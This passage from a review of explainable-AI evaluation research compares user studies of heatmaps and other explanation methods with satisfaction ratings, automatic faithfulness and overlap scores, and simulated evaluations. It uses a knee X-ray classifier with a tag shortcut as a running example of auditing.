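| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

The researchers planned five comparisons in advance. For each, they tested whether the less correct heatmap lowered accuracy and whether they could rule out a loss of 10 percentage points or more, which is two extra mistakes in 20 trials. Accuracy was 14.6 points lower with 70% correct heatmaps than with fully correct ones, and 16.5 points lower with 55% correct ones. Both losses were significant, as was the 8.1-point loss between 85% and 70%. Between 70% and 55%, the difference was only 1.9 points, and the researchers could rule out a loss of 10 points or more.

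The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. A slightly misplaced heatmap may therefore have no effect on users' accuracy, or it may reduce it considerably. This uncertainty matters because Baer and colleagues think that real explanation methods could plausibly differ by about as much as the 85% and 100% conditions.

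They suggest a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make no difference. The lack of change below 70% is weak evidence for this, because participants at 70% were already within five points of guessing and had little room to get worse.

With fully correct heatmaps, participants' scores fell into two clusters, one near chance and one high, and 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the test curves correctly. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody predicted more than 75% of the curves correctly. So better heatmaps mostly increased the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, and many people still scored near chance even with fully correct ones. Every participant saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether a badly placed heatmap is worse than none.

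### Ratings and predictions

After the test, participants rated five statements from Hoffman and colleagues' Explanation Satisfaction Scale. The ratings correlated strongly with each other, at 0.65 to 0.83. Averaged across the four groups, none correlated with prediction accuracy at more than 0.24.

The correlations with accuracy were higher with fully correct heatmaps, ranging from 0.28 to 0.43. These figures are imprecise because there were only 51 people, so the correlation of 0.43 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6. With less correct heatmaps, most correlations were close to zero, even at 85% correctness, where some participants still predicted very well.

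Baer and colleagues then split the group with fully correct heatmaps in two. Among people who predicted at least 80% correctly, ratings and accuracy still correlated at 0.21 to 0.33. Among the rest, the correlations were between −0.15 and 0.10. Splitting a group by the outcome distorts correlations, and both subgroups were small, so this is only weak evidence that people who didn't understand the AI were poor judges of how far they were from understanding it. In the 70% and 55% groups, whose predictions were hardly better than guesses, 40% and 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with fully correct heatmaps.

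The correlations may be weak because satisfaction items don't cover prediction. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a six-item scale that does, with statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." They tested it on 200 people who studied 20 restaurant reviews that a classifier had labeled positive or negative, then predicted its labels for new reviews. The scale was internally consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87, but its correlation with correct predictions was 0.05.

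The experiment also showed that different things affect how well people feel they can predict a classifier and how well they actually can. Participants who saw each word's importance as a heatmap felt better able to predict the classifier than those who saw the same numbers as a bar chart, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. For two other groups, Schuff and colleagues added random noise to the classifier's word scores. The noise made participants' predictions significantly worse but did not change how predictable they felt the classifier was. Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants judged the reviews themselves and assumed the classifier would agree, which made it seem familiar. An engineer who can read X-rays could easily make the same mistake with the knee classifier.

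Schuff and colleagues did find a link when they used a statistical model that allowed for curved relationships and held trust, time taken and other factors constant. People who felt better able to predict the classifier were moderately more accurate, while people who trusted it more were less accurate. The two ratings correlated at 0.56 with each other, so their opposite effects would largely cancel in an analysis that doesn't separate them. Taken alone, the total from the predictability questionnaire correlates with accuracy at only 0.05.

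In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had already tested the link for individual explanations. They asked 32 students to predict the outputs of small neural networks that classified film reviews or estimated people's income bracket. When predicting outputs for edited inputs (the counterfactual part), the students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?"

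Students did not clearly predict better after explanations they rated highly. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points. For incomes, the range was −2.6 to 5.3. Hase and Bansal point out that these results do not rule out an association, and the upper ends of the ranges are substantial. If accuracy rose by five points with each step in rating, it would be roughly 30 points higher for an explanation rated 7 than for one rated 1.

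### Predicting outputs and naming the rule

Baer and colleagues also asked participants to describe the pattern the AI used. Of the 23 people who saw fully correct heatmaps and predicted at least 80% of the curves, only 12 named the right rule. Nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern.

The two abilities still agreed better than ratings and predictions did. Of the 28 people in that group who scored below 80%, only two named the rule, compared with about half of those who scored above. With both measures reduced to yes or no, the correlation is about 0.5. The link was weaker with 85% heatmaps, where only eight of the 17 people who named the rule got at least 80% of their predictions right.

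Psychologists have seen the same gap in simpler tasks. In *Auditory perceptual maps in humans and mice share common structures*, 152 people learned to tell sounds apart by trial and error. In the easiest task, 97% reached the performance criterion and 89% could state the rule afterwards. In the hardest, 12% reached the criterion and 5% could state the rule, but these were mostly different people.

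Buschmeier (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, calls these two outcomes of an explanation "enabledness" (knowing how to do or decide something) and "comprehension" (knowing that something is the case). Forward simulation mainly tests enabledness. A participant in the curve experiment might have learned to match shapes under the heatmap to classes without realizing that peaks mean Class A.

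An auditor needs comprehension because she has to report the defect. If the knee engineer tells the hospital that the classifier reads the tag, a colleague can check by covering the tags and seeing whether the diagnoses change. The hospital would learn nothing about the tag if she reported only that she can predict nine diagnoses in ten. The people who predicted well but named the wrong rule would have led a colleague to test the wrong rule.

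But naming a rule is only part of an audit. The simulated AI classified every curve correctly, so its rule wasn't a defect, and the researchers asked participants directly for the pattern. An auditor has to think to ask what rule the AI follows, and then recognise that the rule is a defect. Baer and colleagues propose a further study to test whether users notice when the AI follows a flawed rule and the explanation shows it accurately.

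Free-text descriptions are also harder to score than predictions. Two coders sorted the 200 answers into correct, incorrect and none, and at first agreed on 173. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.745. They settled the other 27 by discussion. Some answers were so short that just mentioning "peaks" could count as correct. People who saw misplaced heatmaps could accurately describe what the heatmap highlighted and still get no credit, because it highlighted the wrong thing.

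Coding errors alone probably don't explain the gap between predicting and naming. Of the 23 good predictors, 11 failed to name the rule. If the final codes were wrong as often as the coders had first disagreed, only about three of the 23 would have the wrong code. A more likely explanation is that some of the 11 understood the rule but couldn't put it into words, since an unlabelled curve is hard to describe. A hospital tag would be easier to describe.

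### Rankings of explanation methods

A developer choosing between methods wants to know whether different measures would lead to the same choice. Hase and Bansal compared five methods on this point:

- LIME fits a simple model around one input and lists the features with the largest weights.
- Anchor gives a rule that is nearly always enough for the prediction.
- The prototype method shows the most similar case among a set of stored examples.
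- The decision boundary method edits the input step by step until the prediction changes.
- The composite combines all four.

Students predicted the model's outputs before and after they saw the explanations, so the change in accuracy estimates what the explanations added. Hase and Bansal also balanced the test cases so that the model was right on half of them. A student who assumed that the model was always right would score only 50%. The same precaution would help with the knee classifier, because an experimenter who deliberately included many of the model's errors would include the X-rays that it gets wrong because of the tag, even if she had never noticed the tag.

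When Hase and Bansal combined their forward and counterfactual tests, only LIME on the income data clearly improved people's predictions, by 11.25 points. LIME also had the highest average rating on that data, 5.36 out of 7. The composite method had the second-highest rating, 5.10, but improved predictions by only 0.33 points. Across all five methods, the rank correlation between rating and improvement works out at 0.30 for the income data and 0.40 for the film reviews. With five methods, correlations this small could easily be due to chance.

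The best method differed even between kinds of prediction test. When Hase and Bansal combined the two datasets, prototypes improved counterfactual predictions by 9.53 points, the only significant gain in that analysis. In forward simulation, where students made predictions without the explanations in front of them, accuracy with prototypes was 2.64 points lower than before they saw the explanations, a difference well within the range of chance.

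*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) added automatic scores to the comparison. Its 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology, evaluated ResNet50, a standard image classifier. Each saw heatmaps from one of three methods. LIME cuts an image into sections and picks out the important ones. Grad-CAM lays warm colours over the regions that contributed most. Guided Backpropagation traces the output back to individual pixels, producing what looks like a drawing of edges.

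For each of 12 kinds of object, participants saw three images with their heatmaps. They estimated what percentage of such images the classifier got right, then predicted whether it would be right on each of six more.

| Method | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions | Automatic scores on which it was best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 3.98 | 18.1 points | 37% | 2 of 7 |
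| Guided Backpropagation | 3.91 | 20.3 points | 39% | 4 of 7 |
| LIME | 3.87 | 21.3 points | 40% | 1 of 7 |

Questionnaires showed no significant difference in satisfaction or trust between the methods. With Grad-CAM, users estimated accuracy significantly better than with the other two methods, and made significantly fewer wrong predictions than with LIME. But Guided Backpropagation had the best automatic scores. A developer would therefore choose a different method depending on whether she relied on users' performance or on the automatic scores.

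Grad-CAM's advantage may be partly due to how its heatmaps were displayed. They lay over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's showed the photograph only faintly and Guided Backpropagation's had no background. Kares and colleagues put the original image above every heatmap to reduce this difference. People did not perform impressively with any of the methods, given that random guessing would have been wrong about half the time.

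They also tested whether, within one method, participants made better judgements about the classifier on the kinds of object whose heatmaps had better automatic scores. Seven scores and three methods gave 21 tests. Twelve were significant, but in seven of those, better scores went with worse judgements.

Two scores did better than the rest. Deletion measures how far the model's confidence falls when a program blacks out pixels in order of their supposed importance. A good deletion score was associated with better judgements for Guided Backpropagation and LIME. The energy pointing game measures how much of the heatmap lies inside a box that people have drawn around the object. A good score on it was associated with better judgements for Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, though Colin and colleagues (2022) had found no such link.

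All 21 results rest on only 12 kinds of object, and the analysis accounted for differences between participants but not for other differences between the objects. If the classifier's accuracy was easier to guess for some objects, that alone could produce a significant result in either direction. The energy pointing game is also a bad choice for finding shortcuts, because a heatmap that correctly marked the hospital tag would lie outside any box around the knee joint and get a low score.

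### Rankings that change with the task

The same measure can also give different results when the task changes. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments that used the same 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether each meal's fat content was above a certain level. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations showed either four photographs of meals it classed as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

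In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had both the AI's recommendation and an explanation. People who predicted the AI's decisions preferred the example photographs by 62% to 38%, while people who made their own decisions preferred the ingredient lists by 63% to 37%. Trust followed the same pattern. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people predicting an AI's decisions have to study its explanations, so they prefer the kind that takes less effort, while people making their own decisions can skip the explanations.

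Eleven people later did the decision task in person while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the photographs, as most people had in the prediction experiment. The group was very small, but the result fits the suggestion, because talking through a decision also makes people attend to the explanation.

Prediction accuracy was 64% with both kinds of explanation, so a researcher who used only that test would have found no difference between them. In the decision task, people did about equally well with either explanation when the AI was right. When it was wrong, people with photographs gave the correct answer 63% of the time and people with ingredient lists only 48%. Users preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more while making decisions, even though the lists helped them less with the AI's mistakes. Catching a mistake about one plate of food is a much smaller task than finding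 a recurring defect, but it is closer to auditing than anything else the two experiments measured.

### Where the measures agree

Buçinca and colleagues found that their measures agreed when they compared explanations with no explanations. People who saw the AI's recommendations with explanations trusted the AI more, found it more helpful and said they understood it better than people who saw the recommendations alone. They also made more correct decisions, 74% compared with 68%. The measures gave conflicting results only about which kind of explanation was better.

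However, just getting an explanation may be enough to please people. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught 189 people to choose the best age for claiming a US state pension. One group got useful explanations, such as that people with a long life expectancy should claim later because the monthly payments will be higher. Another got empty explanations, which only repeated that the correct age would pay the most, and a third got none. In a later test without explanations, the average error was 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. The useful-explanation group's error was significantly lower than the empty-explanation group's, but the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

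The same experiment did show some agreement between individual participants' ratings and their errors. Those who said that the practice session had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.39), as did those who said that the explanations had helped them understand (−0.32). But as in Silva and colleagues' experiment, participants already knew how well they were doing when they filled in the questionnaire, and Shymanski and colleagues also conclude that participants' performance influenced their ratings. An auditor doesn't have that feedback, because nobody tells her whether she missed a defect.

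Asking people what a system is trying to achieve comes closer to an audit. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals, one of which was to lose a life as fast as possible. The study's 100 participants had to use an explanation of an agent's behaviour to pick its goal from the four. Picking from a list is easier than naming a rule unprompted, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

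| Explanation | Correct goal | Confidence (1 to 5) | Ease (1 to 5) | Understanding (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Description and chart of expected rewards | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Heatmap | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

The videos were best on every measure, so a developer choosing by ratings would have made the right choice. But the second most accurate method had the lowest score on every rating. Across the four methods, the rank correlation between accuracy and each rating is 0.40, and a correlation at least that high would occur by chance about three times in eight.

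How well the participants' confidence in single answers matched their accuracy also depended on the method. With the videos, they were right on 60% of the answers they felt very confident about and 31% of those they felt unconfident about. With descriptions of the next action, they were right on only 21% of their very confident answers, slightly worse than guessing. The ratings in Baer and colleagues' study followed the same pattern, with some relation to accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct and almost none otherwise. An auditor can therefore use her confidence as a guide only when the explanation is good, and she usually cannot tell whether it is.

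## Do automatic scores predict how useful an explanation is to people?

Developers can compute automatic scores for thousands of heatmaps without recruiting anyone, but Kares and colleagues compared only three explanation methods and found little sign that those with better scores helped people more. Other researchers have tested this with more methods and tasks, but most measured how well people predicted or checked a model's outputs. Only one of the studies here tested whether people could tell if a model had a planted bug.

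### How the scores work

Deletion scores test whether the model depends on the pixels that a heatmap marks as important. A program computes the score in five steps.

1. It runs the model on the image and records the output for the predicted class.
2. It ranks the pixels by their importance in the heatmap.
3. It replaces the top few per cent with pixels from an uninformative image, such as a plain grey one, and runs the model again.
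4. It repeats this with the next few per cent until nothing of the original image is left.
5. It plots the output against the share of pixels removed and measures the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means the output fell as soon as the supposedly important pixels were removed. Insertion instead starts from the uninformative image and adds the most important pixels first, so a large area is good, as the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) explains.

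Overlap scores compare the heatmap with a region a person has marked, usually a box around the object. In the pointing game, a heatmap scores a hit if its brightest point lies inside the box. Intersection over union (IoU) keeps only the heatmap pixels above some brightness, then divides the area they share with the box by the total area that they and the box cover.

Suppose the knee classifier gives an X-ray a 0.9 probability of arthritis, mostly because of the hospital tag. Heatmap A ranks the tag first, then the joint, the bone and the background. Heatmap B ranks the joint first, then the bone, the tag and the background. The program removes one region at a time.

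| Heatmap | Nothing removed | One region | Two | Three | All four | Area under the curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.525 |

(The first and last outputs count half, so the area for A is (0.45 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05) / 4.)

Deletion correctly ranks A above B. But suppose a radiologist has drawn a box around the joint. A's brightest point is outside the box, and A's IoU is 0. If the box covers 40 squares of a grid, B's bright region covers 30, and the two share 25, then B's IoU is 25 / (40 + 30 − 25), or 0.56. Both overlap scores rank B higher, although B hides the defect. These scores make sense only if the model uses the same features as a person would.

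Deletion scores can mislead because a half-erased X-ray looks like nothing in the training data, so the output may fall because the image is strange and not because the missing pixels mattered. One variant, ROAR, deals with this by retraining the classifier after each removal. The choice of replacement pixels also affects the score, since a method that uses the same replacement internally will tend to score better. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still measures faithfulness by subtracting the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve, but notes that the result can be sensitive to the settings.

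### Learning to predict a classifier from heatmaps

No one looks at the heatmap in any of these calculations. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) measured how much six heatmap methods helped people, then compared the results with automatic scores. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed a practice session, a quiz on the instructions and some attention checks.

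Each participant worked on one task under one of eight conditions, with about 30 people in each. Six groups saw heatmaps from different methods. A baseline group saw no heatmaps, and a control group saw heatmaps that highlighted the eye-catching parts of the image and were computed without using the classifier.

In the learning phase, participants studied five images, each with the classifier's answer and, except in the baseline group, a heatmap. In the test phase, they predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images. They could look back at the five examples, but the new images came without heatmaps, because a heatmap can give away the answer without helping anyone understand the model. Participants went through both phases three times, so they had studied 5 examples by the first test, 10 by the second and 15 by the third.

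The usefulness of a method after K examples is

Utility-K = accuracy with explanations / accuracy without explanations.

The overall Utility is the area under the curve of these ratios, which here is very close to their average. On the first task, people who had learned from Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the answers correctly in the three tests, an average of about 82%. The baseline group averaged about 62%, so Grad-CAM's Utility was 1.34.

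The three tasks used different classifiers. The first distinguished huskies from wolves, but the researchers had trained it on biased images, so it relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The second sorted leaves into two plant families that a layperson cannot easily tell apart. The third was a standard classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and participants saw its answers for two kinds of fox that it often confuses. Like Hase and Bansal, the researchers made sure half of the classifiers' answers on the husky and fox tasks were wrong.

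| Method | How it makes a heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | Marks broad regions that contributed to the output | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | Covers one patch at a time and watches the output | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | Averages Saliency over noisy copies of the image | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients on the way from a blank image to the real one | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
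| Saliency | Marks pixels where a tiny change would most alter the output | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel's own value | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | Ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

On the husky task, Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no explanation, as were Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on the leaf task. On the fox task, no method exceeded 1.00, and the differences were not significant.

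The six methods ranked very differently on the first two tasks. Saliency tied for last place on the huskies and for first on the leaves, and the rank correlation between the tasks was −0.13. Colin and colleagues suspect this is because the relevant features differ in size. Saliency produces scattered dots, which suit the fine veins and edges of a leaf but make a snowy background hard to recognise. Grad-CAM marks large areas and is too coarse for veins. So even a score based on people's performance with one model may be a poor guide to which method will help with another.

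### Faithfulness, complexity and similarity

Colin and colleagues subtracted the deletion score from 1, so that higher is better, and plotted this faithfulness score against Utility for all six methods and three tasks. Faithfulness did not explain why heatmaps failed on the foxes. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods were among those with the best faithfulness scores. Insertion did not predict Utility any better, and neither did μFidelity, which removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the output falls by as much as the heatmap implies.

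Colin and colleagues call the hint of a negative relationship "rather alarming". However, each task gives only six data points, one per method, and a correlation across six points has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant. The experiment can't establish that more faithful heatmaps are less useful or rule out a moderate positive link. Faithfulness must matter at some level, since participants in the controlled test by Baer and colleagues predicted worse when the heatmaps were clearly misplaced. The six real methods may differ too little in faithfulness for this effect to show, or other properties may matter more.

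Smaller comparisons had already shown the same disagreement. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) reports that automatic scores did not even rank methods consistently. In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) also found that such scores did not reflect what helped people.

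Colin and colleagues next tested whether simpler heatmaps are more useful. They measured complexity by compressing each heatmap as a JPEG, since a simple picture compresses to a smaller file. On the husky task, the least complex heatmaps were the most useful. The results on the leaf task were inconclusive. On the fox task, the heatmaps were not complex enough for complexity to explain why they failed.

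Colin and colleagues' last idea was that heatmaps show which parts of an image the classifier uses, but not which features of those parts matter. If a heatmap marks a fox's ears, the user still doesn't know whether their shape, colour or size matters. This should be a bigger problem when the marked parts look alike in both classes. So the researchers took the regions each method marked as most important and used a program that approximates human judgement to rate how similar those regions looked across the two classes.

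This measure had a strong negative correlation with Utility across all the tasks and methods. On the husky task, it ranked the six methods in almost the reverse order of their Utility, with the lowest similarity for Grad-CAM. But on the leaves task, the rank correlation from the published figures is only about −0.3. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps may stop being useful above a certain similarity, and all the fox heatmaps scored at least 0.378. Yet Integrated Gradients scored 0.411 on the leaves, higher than any method on the foxes, and still helped people significantly, so a sharp threshold seems unlikely. With only three tasks, many other differences between the tasks could explain the overall correlation.

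Of the three tasks, the husky task is closest to an audit, because a participant who works out that the classifier labels snowy images "wolf" has found the shortcut. But Colin and colleagues scored participants only on their predictions and didn't ask them whether the classifier was defective. Every participant in that task saw the same biased model, so the study couldn't measure false alarms about sound models. Participants also had much more reason to be suspicious than the knee engineer would, because they had read in the instructions that the AI made mistakes and could see that many of its answers were wrong.

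### Overlap scores and checking single answers

In the same year, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen) asked 320 members of the public whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence. Most groups also saw one kind of explanation: a Grad-CAM heatmap, a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation (which searches for the pixels that best support the label), or the three most similar training images with that label. A further group saw heatmaps from a separate program that finds the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier.

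A third of the photographs had correct labels and a third had wrong ones. The rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the classifier fail.

| What users saw besides the photograph and label | Correct on ImageNet | Correct on dog breeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
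| Confidence and object-finder heatmap | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown similar images did significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM or the object finder. On dog breeds, which most people can't tell apart, people did significantly worse with similar images or Extremal Perturbation than with confidence alone. But similar images came first on dog breeds too when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the others by how often they occur in practice, so the best explanation depended on how common each kind of error was.

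An object finder should do very well on overlap scores, because it is designed to mark the object. It contains no information about the classifier, yet people were about as accurate with it as with Grad-CAM.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether overlap scores predict how accurately users judge photographs. For each heatmap method and dataset, they correlated the heatmap scores of 150 correctly labelled photographs with the share of users who judged each photograph correctly. The scores were the pointing game, IoU and weakly supervised localisation, which counts a heatmap as correct if a box around its bright region has an IoU above 0.5 with the person's box.

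The highest correlations were for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, at 0.22 for IoU, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for localisation. All other correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. People often made the right decision even when the heatmap missed the object almost completely.

These correlations probably understate the link. Each method had roughly 32 users, who each judged 30 of 450 images, so only about two people saw any given image with any given explanation. That makes human accuracy on a single image a very noisy measure. If its reliability were 0.4, a true correlation of 0.35 would appear as 0.22. But even a correlation of 0.35 would leave most of the variation unexplained.

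The analysis also compared photographs within one method, whereas a developer choosing a method needs a comparison between methods. The classifier was right about all 150 photographs, so users could be correct only by accepting its answer. The correlations therefore don't show whether heatmaps with better overlap help people notice errors.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the main comparison with 11 machine learning researchers, in case laypeople didn't know how to read heatmaps. Those shown similar images averaged 76.7% and those shown Grad-CAM heatmaps averaged 68.0%, so experts also did worse with heatmaps, although the groups were very small.

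### Heatmaps that give away the answer

Automatic scores might fail to predict usefulness because no existing heatmap is good enough to help people. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, therefore included an "oracle", an artificial heatmap they designed to be as helpful as possible.

Their participants, who all had some machine learning experience, compared two classifiers that were supposed to detect buses and trains. The researchers had trained one on correct labels and the other on images of cars, vans and trucks mislabelled as buses and trains, so the second was really a car detector. Participants studied 32 examples of both classifiers' outputs, then said which classifier was more likely to be right on each of 12 new images.

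If a classifier detected a bus or train, the oracle marked a vehicle, or an arbitrary rectangle if there was no vehicle. If the classifier detected neither, the oracle marked some other object. When both classifiers gave the same answer, the oracle made the mark brighter for the more confident one. A participant who compared the two heatmaps correctly could always find the right answer.

People who saw oracle heatmaps with both the 32 examples and the new images chose correctly 75.6% of the time, compared with 67.8% for people without explanations. The difference was not significant (p = 0.249). People who saw oracle heatmaps only with the examples chose correctly 72.2% of the time. Accuracy varied most with SmoothGrad, from 80.0% when people saw it only with the examples to 48.9% when they also saw it with the new images.

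Im and colleagues divided only 43 people among seven conditions, about six in each. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the oracle's true effect on accuracy could be anywhere from a loss of about 5 percentage points to a gain of about 21. The experiment shows that an excellent heatmap does not guarantee good decisions, but it is too small to show that such a heatmap is useless.

The participants' written descriptions may matter more for auditing than their decisions. The defect was false positives on cars or other vehicles. Five of the 12 people who saw the oracle mentioned it, compared with three of the 24 who saw real heatmaps and one of the six who saw none. These numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a researcher who measured only decisions would have dismissed an explanation that helped people notice the defect.

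In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change one classifier's answer. The simplest pattern was that blurring never changed a "no" to a "yes". Five of the six people without explanations described this pattern, compared with three of the 24 who had real heatmaps and four of the 12 who had the oracle. The heatmaps may have drawn attention to details of single images and away from the overall pattern.

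### SimEvals

Unlike deletion and overlap scores, simulated evaluations (SimEvals) take account of what the user wants to do. An algorithm does the user's task in place of a participant, and its accuracy is the explanation's score. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes the general version of the method that Chen and Talwalkar's group used for the fraud analysts.

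Their data-bug task shows how it works. Chen and colleagues took both the task and the bug from an earlier study of data scientists.

1. The researchers draw many smaller datasets from one dataset about people's incomes. In some of them, they plant a bug by replacing the ages of 10% of the people who earn over $50,000 with the average age, 38.
2. They train a separate model on each dataset and generate explanations of its predictions.
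3. They show the algorithm a set of people from one dataset, with the model's prediction and an explanation for each person. From many labelled sets, the algorithm learns to tell whether the dataset contains the bug.
4. They test it on new sets. They do this separately for each explanation method and compare the accuracies.

The methods were LIME, SHAP and GAM. SHAP gives each feature a share of the credit for a prediction. A GAM (generalised additive model) predicts by adding up separate contributions from its features, so the explanation is part of the model.

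The algorithm was right only 63% of the time with SHAP and 65% with GAM when each set had one person, but almost every time with either method when each set had 100 people. A single explanation contained too little information about the bug, which shows up only as a pattern across many people.

Chen and colleagues then gave the same task to 80 online workers, 20 for each kind of information. The workers saw scatter plots of 1,000 data points at a time. They practised on 15 cases, with feedback after every five, and then took a test of 15 more. In a separate what-if task, another 80 workers had to say whether a model's output would go up if a given feature increased.

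| Information provided | Data bug: algorithm | Data bug: people | What-if: algorithm | What-if: people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 100% | 67.4% | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| GAM | 100% | 64.4% | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| No explanation | 67.3% | 40.7% | 60.3% | 48.6% |

The algorithm and people agreed on the large differences between explanations. In the data-bug task, SHAP and GAM were best for both, and people did significantly better with them than with LIME. In the what-if task, LIME was far ahead for both, but the small differences among the other options did not match. For the algorithm, SHAP came second and no explanation came last, while people did slightly better with no explanation than with GAM or SHAP. Chen and colleagues warn against relying on small differences.

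A third task compared the algorithm with Hase and Bansal's results for forward simulation. LIME came first, Anchor second and no explanation last for both the algorithm and people, but the people's scores were so close that their order may be partly due to chance. An algorithm that ranked the options at random would have had a 1 in 72 chance of getting the best one right in both prediction tasks and the best two right in the data-bug task. This is encouraging evidence that the algorithm can predict which explanation methods are more useful to people, although it comes from only three tasks, which the researchers chose themselves.

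The algorithm identified the bug from SHAP explanations every time, but people using them were right only about two-thirds of the time.

### Why the task matters

Both the algorithm and people did better with LIME on the what-if question and with SHAP on the data bug, so no single ranking of the two methods would have been right for both tasks.

This is because the methods calculate different things. LIME approximates how the model behaves around one input, so it can indicate whether raising a feature will raise the output. SHAP divides up the credit for a prediction the model has already made. A feature can correctly receive positive credit even though increasing it further would lower the output, so SHAP may describe the prediction accurately without indicating how the output would change if the feature were raised.

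For a given model and set of heatmaps, the deletion score is the same whether the user wants to predict outputs, check labels or look for a shortcut. A score designed for one of these tasks can reward explanations that contain the information the task requires.

SimEval is difficult to use for auditing because somebody has to define the task. In the data-bug task, both the algorithm and the human participants learned from labelled examples of the bug they had to detect, so they were checking for a known problem. The knee engineer has no labelled examples of classifiers that read tags. A more relevant SimEval would train the algorithm on several kinds of defect and test it on a kind it had never seen. Chen and colleagues did not try this, so their results can't show whether the forecasts would still match how well people do.

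### Language models as simulated users

Each SimEval needs its own training data, but a language model can follow written instructions much as a participant would. *ConSim* (2025) uses GPT-4o-mini and versions of Gemini 1.5 as simulated users of concept explanations. The paper presents the results as an approximation that can justify a later study with people but not replace one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still trains a simulated user, and scores an explanation by how much it raises the simulated user's accuracy. The paper relies on earlier evidence that such scores correlate with usefulness to people.

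In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) adapted five earlier human studies for 14 language models. Four of the studies ranked kinds of explanation. The average rank correlation between the models' order and the human order was 0.76 for persuading people to see a film, 0.71 for teaching, 0.67 for relying on an AI's advice and 0.57 for improving a classifier. The fifth study was about how willing people were to follow advice after a rejected loan application.

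Correlations of this size are weaker evidence than they look. Every study except the film study ranked only three conditions, and a random ranking of three has a 50% chance of giving a correlation of 0.5 or more. The 14 language models also aren't independent tests, because they were all given the same materials and their answers are compared with the same human results.

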